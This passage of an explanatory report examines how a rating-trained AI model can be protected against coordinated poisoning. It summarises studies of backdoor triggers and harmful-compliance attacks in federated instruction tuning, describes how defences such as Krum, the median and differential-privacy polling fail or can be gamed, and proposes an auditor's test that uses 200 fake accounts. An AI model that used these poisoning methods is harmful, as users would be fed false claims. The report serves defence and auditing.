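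To undo a bad update quickly, the operator needs a saved copy of every released version. But if the attack on the clinic happened 30 nights ago, restoring the version from before the attack would discard 3 million ratings to remove 200. An operator that had stored ratings by pseudonymous account could retrain without those 200 and keep the rest.

Even then, some damage might remain. After the first night, honest users rated answers that the corrupted model wrote, so their ratings may reflect the false claims too. The operator should also leave out later ratings of answers about the clinic and have a reviewer check the retrained model's answers.

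### Evidence from federated tuning of language models

If users' phones trained the assistant, as they did with the keyboard, the operator would not need the conversations for training. But phones don't have enough memory. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB of memory per billion parameters, while typical phones in 2025 had 4 to 16 GB in total.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed for training by leaving the model's own parameters fixed and training small additions to them. For example, a grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million parameters. LoRA with a rank of 4 trains two thin grids instead, one of 4,096 by 4 and the other of 4 by 4,096. Together they have 32,768 parameters, about 0.2% as many.

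The device must still hold the whole model and the intermediate results of each calculation. *Beyond End-to-End* (2026) reports that tuning a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 27 GB even with small additions of this kind. The intermediate results grow with the length of the text, and *SMELL* (2026) estimates that LoRA needs about 145 GB for a text of 16,000 tokens.

*CooperLLM* (2026) emulated a group of 200 devices with between 4 and 64 GB of memory each. None could train all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. With LoRA, 25% could take part if the texts were about 1,000 tokens long, and 10% if they were about 4,000. The group had more memory than phones do, since a quarter of the devices had at least 32 GB. No device could have taken part in a network of phones with 16 GB or less. If only expensive devices can take part, their owners have more influence over the model,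 much as people with wifi at home had more influence over the keyboard. Daly and colleagues concluded in 2024 that training billions of parameters on consumer devices was not feasible, even with methods such as LoRA.

Federated tuning of large models is therefore more practical for organisations, which can use bigger machines. Experiments with organisations are still relevant to an assistant, because in some of them the attacker is an ordinary user whose data an honest organisation collects. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies this situation by simulating ten honest organisations that tune models with 7 billion parameters on question-and-answer data, some of it poisoned. When 2% of the examples were poisoned, a trigger word produced the attacker's output more than 70% of the time. Krum, the rule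 that keeps the update closest to its neighbours, almost eliminated the backdoor as long as fewer than half of the organisations had poisoned data, but failed beyond that point.

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the median with the bad examples spread evenly, making up 10% of the data at each of 25 organisations. In 12 of the 16 combinations of attack and dataset, the median left the backdoor about as effective as before, or more so. It helped in the other four. In one of these, where the trigger was a Biblical style of writing, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 9%.

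Their own method examines individual examples instead of whole updates. Each organisation calculates how each of its examples would change the model and groups them by the pattern of change. It sends the centre of its largest group to the server, which uses all the centres to work out what normal data looks like. Each organisation then discards the examples that don't fit. The method found between 92% and 100% of the bad examples and reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in all 16 combinations.

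This is strong evidence for checking contributions one at a time, but the attacks suited the method because the bad examples had a lot in common. Each led to the same misleading sentence with a malicious link. A false rating of a clinic might look like an honest complaint. The method also assumes that most of the data is clean, but 80% of the ratings of the clinic are hostile.

*FedGraph* (2026) likewise finds existing defences limited, and reports good results from a new way of grouping clients before combining their updates. This method could help a consortium decide which members to trust, but the paper tested it on clients with poisoned data, not on accounts that outnumber everyone else on one subject.

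Repairing the combined model may work better than filtering the updates that go into it. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack in which malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The attack reduced the model's score on safety tests by as much as 70%, and six standard defences restored at most 4 percentage points. The researchers think those defences failed because learning to answer a harmful question in detail changes a model in much the same way as learning to answer an ordinary one. When the server trained the combined model further on safe examples, the score recovered by up to 69 points.

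For an assistant, these results favour controls applied after the ratings are combined. Such controls also give the operator more write authority, because it chooses the examples for the final training. The operator could use that training to remove a harmless change that its users wanted.

Differential privacy works on language models of this kind, but it makes them less useful. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) reports that it made models less likely to reveal their training data, and that the loss of usefulness varied with the tuning method. Training all the parameters gave the best balance between privacy and usefulness, but it also needs the most memory.

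### Choosing among options that the operator wrote

Contributors can do less damage if they choose among prepared texts instead of supplying their own. Apple described a method of this kind in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025). Apple wanted to improve its email summaries without collecting anyone's email. The method works like this:

1. Apple uses a language model to write many artificial messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis.
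2. It turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length.
3. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners share analytics data with Apple.
4. Each device compares them with a sample of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest.
5. The device reports its choice with some randomness added, and Apple learns which messages devices chose most often.
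6. Apple can write variations on the popular messages, for instance by replacing tennis with football, and repeat the process before using the results for training or testing.

Contribution is opt-in, and owners can switch it off at any time, according to Apple (2025) in *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*.

An example with invented figures shows how the randomness hides rare choices. Suppose that 10,000 devices each choose one of ten messages. Each device has a 50% chance of reporting its true choice, and otherwise it reports one of the ten at random. A message that no device truly chose gets about 500 reports, give or take about 22. If 300 devices truly chose it, it gets about 650, which is clearly more than chance would produce. If only 20 did, it gets about 510, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Apple uses similar polling to find popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji, and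 says that hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it.

The randomness can also help an attacker. To estimate how many devices truly chose a message, the operator subtracts 500 from the reports and divides by one half. A compromised device can skip the random step and always report the attacker's choice. If 200 devices do so for a message that nobody else chose, it gets about 690 reports, and the estimate is

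$$\frac{690 - 500}{0.5} = 380$$

Each dishonest device therefore counts almost twice.

Even so, the attacker can only make one of Apple's messages more popular. He can't add a false claim, a malicious link or a hidden instruction, because no text from his device reaches Apple. Apple can read every option before any device receives it. Using prewritten options would also solve much of the hypothetical assistant's problem with the clinic. If a reviewer writes the possible answers and none of them contains the false claims, the attacker can't use his 200 accounts to promote those claims.

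But whoever writes the options decides what people can ask for. A sheep farmer whose emails are mostly about lambing will be matched to whichever message is closest, perhaps one about a family visit to a farm. Apple would learn that farm visits are popular but wouldn't learn that it had left out lambing. An operator could include a "none of these" option and publish how often people chose it.

Google's use of artificial text in Gboard gives developers a similar role. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google prompts large language models to turn public articles into chats, or to write messages a user might send to family. Training first on this text instead of ordinary web text made next-word prediction 22.8% more accurate in relative terms. Google then uses small models trained on people's real typing to estimate which artificial sentences are most typical, and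 gives those sentences more weight when training Gboard's proofreading model.

Google's engineers can inspect the artificial text before training on it, which they can't do with people's messages. Typists influence how much each sentence counts but don't supply the sentences. If no sentence contains "outwith", the proofreader can't learn that word from them, however they are weighted. Xu and Zhang also report that training on real typing was still critical when Google launched its small models, so prepared text had missed some of what people type.

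Users could have more say if they helped write the options. An operator could invite proposals, ask an outside panel to choose among them, and publish the rejected ones. Daly and colleagues have begun to explore generating artificial text inside protected hardware, where outsiders could at least read the program that produced it.

Prepared options don't prevent a repeat of the flattery problem seen in GPT-4o, since many people may still choose the more flattering of two answers. The operator has to decide whether to offer that choice.

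### A verdict on each control

The table judges each of the keyboard's controls for an assistant that runs on its operator's servers and learns from ratings.

| Control | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Carries over with changes | It covers the phone app, but web accounts need another cost, such as a waiting period |
| Clipping and caps | Carries over with changes | Caps have to apply to each topic and last for months, because accounts are cheap |
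| Differential privacy | Carries over with changes | It limits what the model retains about one person, but not what 200 accounts can teach it |
| Secure aggregation | Does not carry over | The operator already has the conversation, and needs separate ratings to enforce topic limits and remove attackers |
| Robust aggregation | Does not carry over | Attackers can be the majority on a rare topic |
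| Public processing policies | Carries over with changes | They have to cover the weight of ratings, the filters and the release tests as well as privacy |
| Separate aggregators | Carries over with changes | A second organisation can count choices among options, but would struggle to train a large model |
| Release gate | Carries over | It tests the assistant's behaviour whatever caused it, provided releases are slow enough to test |

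Two of these conclusions depend on how people contribute. If people only choose among prepared options, the operator needs only the totals, so secure aggregation becomes useful again. Robust aggregation could also help a group of companies that tune an assistant together, as long as most of them have clean data.

An operator could publish its caps and minimums but show only an auditor the signs it uses to spot linked accounts. Publishing the limits could tell attackers how many accounts they need, but a limit that works only while it is secret is weak, because attackers can find it by trial and error.

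Differential privacy needs particular care on rare topics, because the added noise can hide the ratings of the smallest groups of honest users while barely affecting an attack. Suppose the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 7 to each topic's total. Three honest ratings give a total of 3, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. The clinic's ratings add up to 50 − 200, or −150, which is more than 20 times the standard deviation in size.

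Noise and secrecy can also hide faults. If the operator relied only on polling like that in the Apple example, and the assistant started giving 30 people a dangerous answer about a medicine, their 30 true reports would raise the expected total from 500 to about 515. The operator would probably not notice, because the total normally varies by more than that. The operator should therefore offer a separate way to report harm, in which a person can choose to show a reviewer the whole conversation.

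### Questions for an auditor

Daly and colleagues set out four privacy principles in 2024: user control and transparency, collecting as little data as possible, anonymous results, and claims that outsiders can verify. None of them covers who may change the model or who approves a release, so an auditor who checked only these principles could approve an assistant that a few hundred accounts can mislead.

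The most direct test is to try the attack on a separate copy of the system. The auditor could create 200 accounts, use them to rate answers about an invented town, and check whether the retrained model repeats the false claims. If it does and no alarm goes off, the controls have failed. If it doesn't, the auditor has learned only that 200 accounts were not enough for this subject, and should repeat the test with more.

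Users can supply some of the evidence. Apple, for example, lets people export a report of the requests their device sent to the company's private cloud.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did contributors agree to take part? | The default setting, and the wording next to the rating button |
| How cheaply can one person control many accounts? | The time and money the auditor spent creating 200 accounts that could contribute |
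| How much can one account change? | The caps in the running code, and the largest number of ratings the operator accepted from one account on one topic |
| Can a small group change answers on a rare topic? | The trial with the invented town |
| How much do ratings count against other goals? | The weights used for each release, and a record of who changed them |
| Which contributions did the operator leave out? | The number of ratings received, rejected by each filter and used, broken down by language and region |
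| Who wrote the options? | The full list of options, the rejected proposals, and how often people chose "none of these" |
| Who can read the conversations? | Access logs and reports that users can export |
| Does the published program match the one that runs? | Attestation reports, the public log, and a copy that the auditor compiled from the source code |
| Could the tests have stopped a release? | Pass marks that the operator wrote down before testing, and examples of versions that failed |
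| Would the tests reveal harm to a small group? | The smallest deliberate fault that the tests detected |
| Can the operator undo a change? | A timed rollback, and a trial in which it retrains without the ratings from accounts that the auditor picked |
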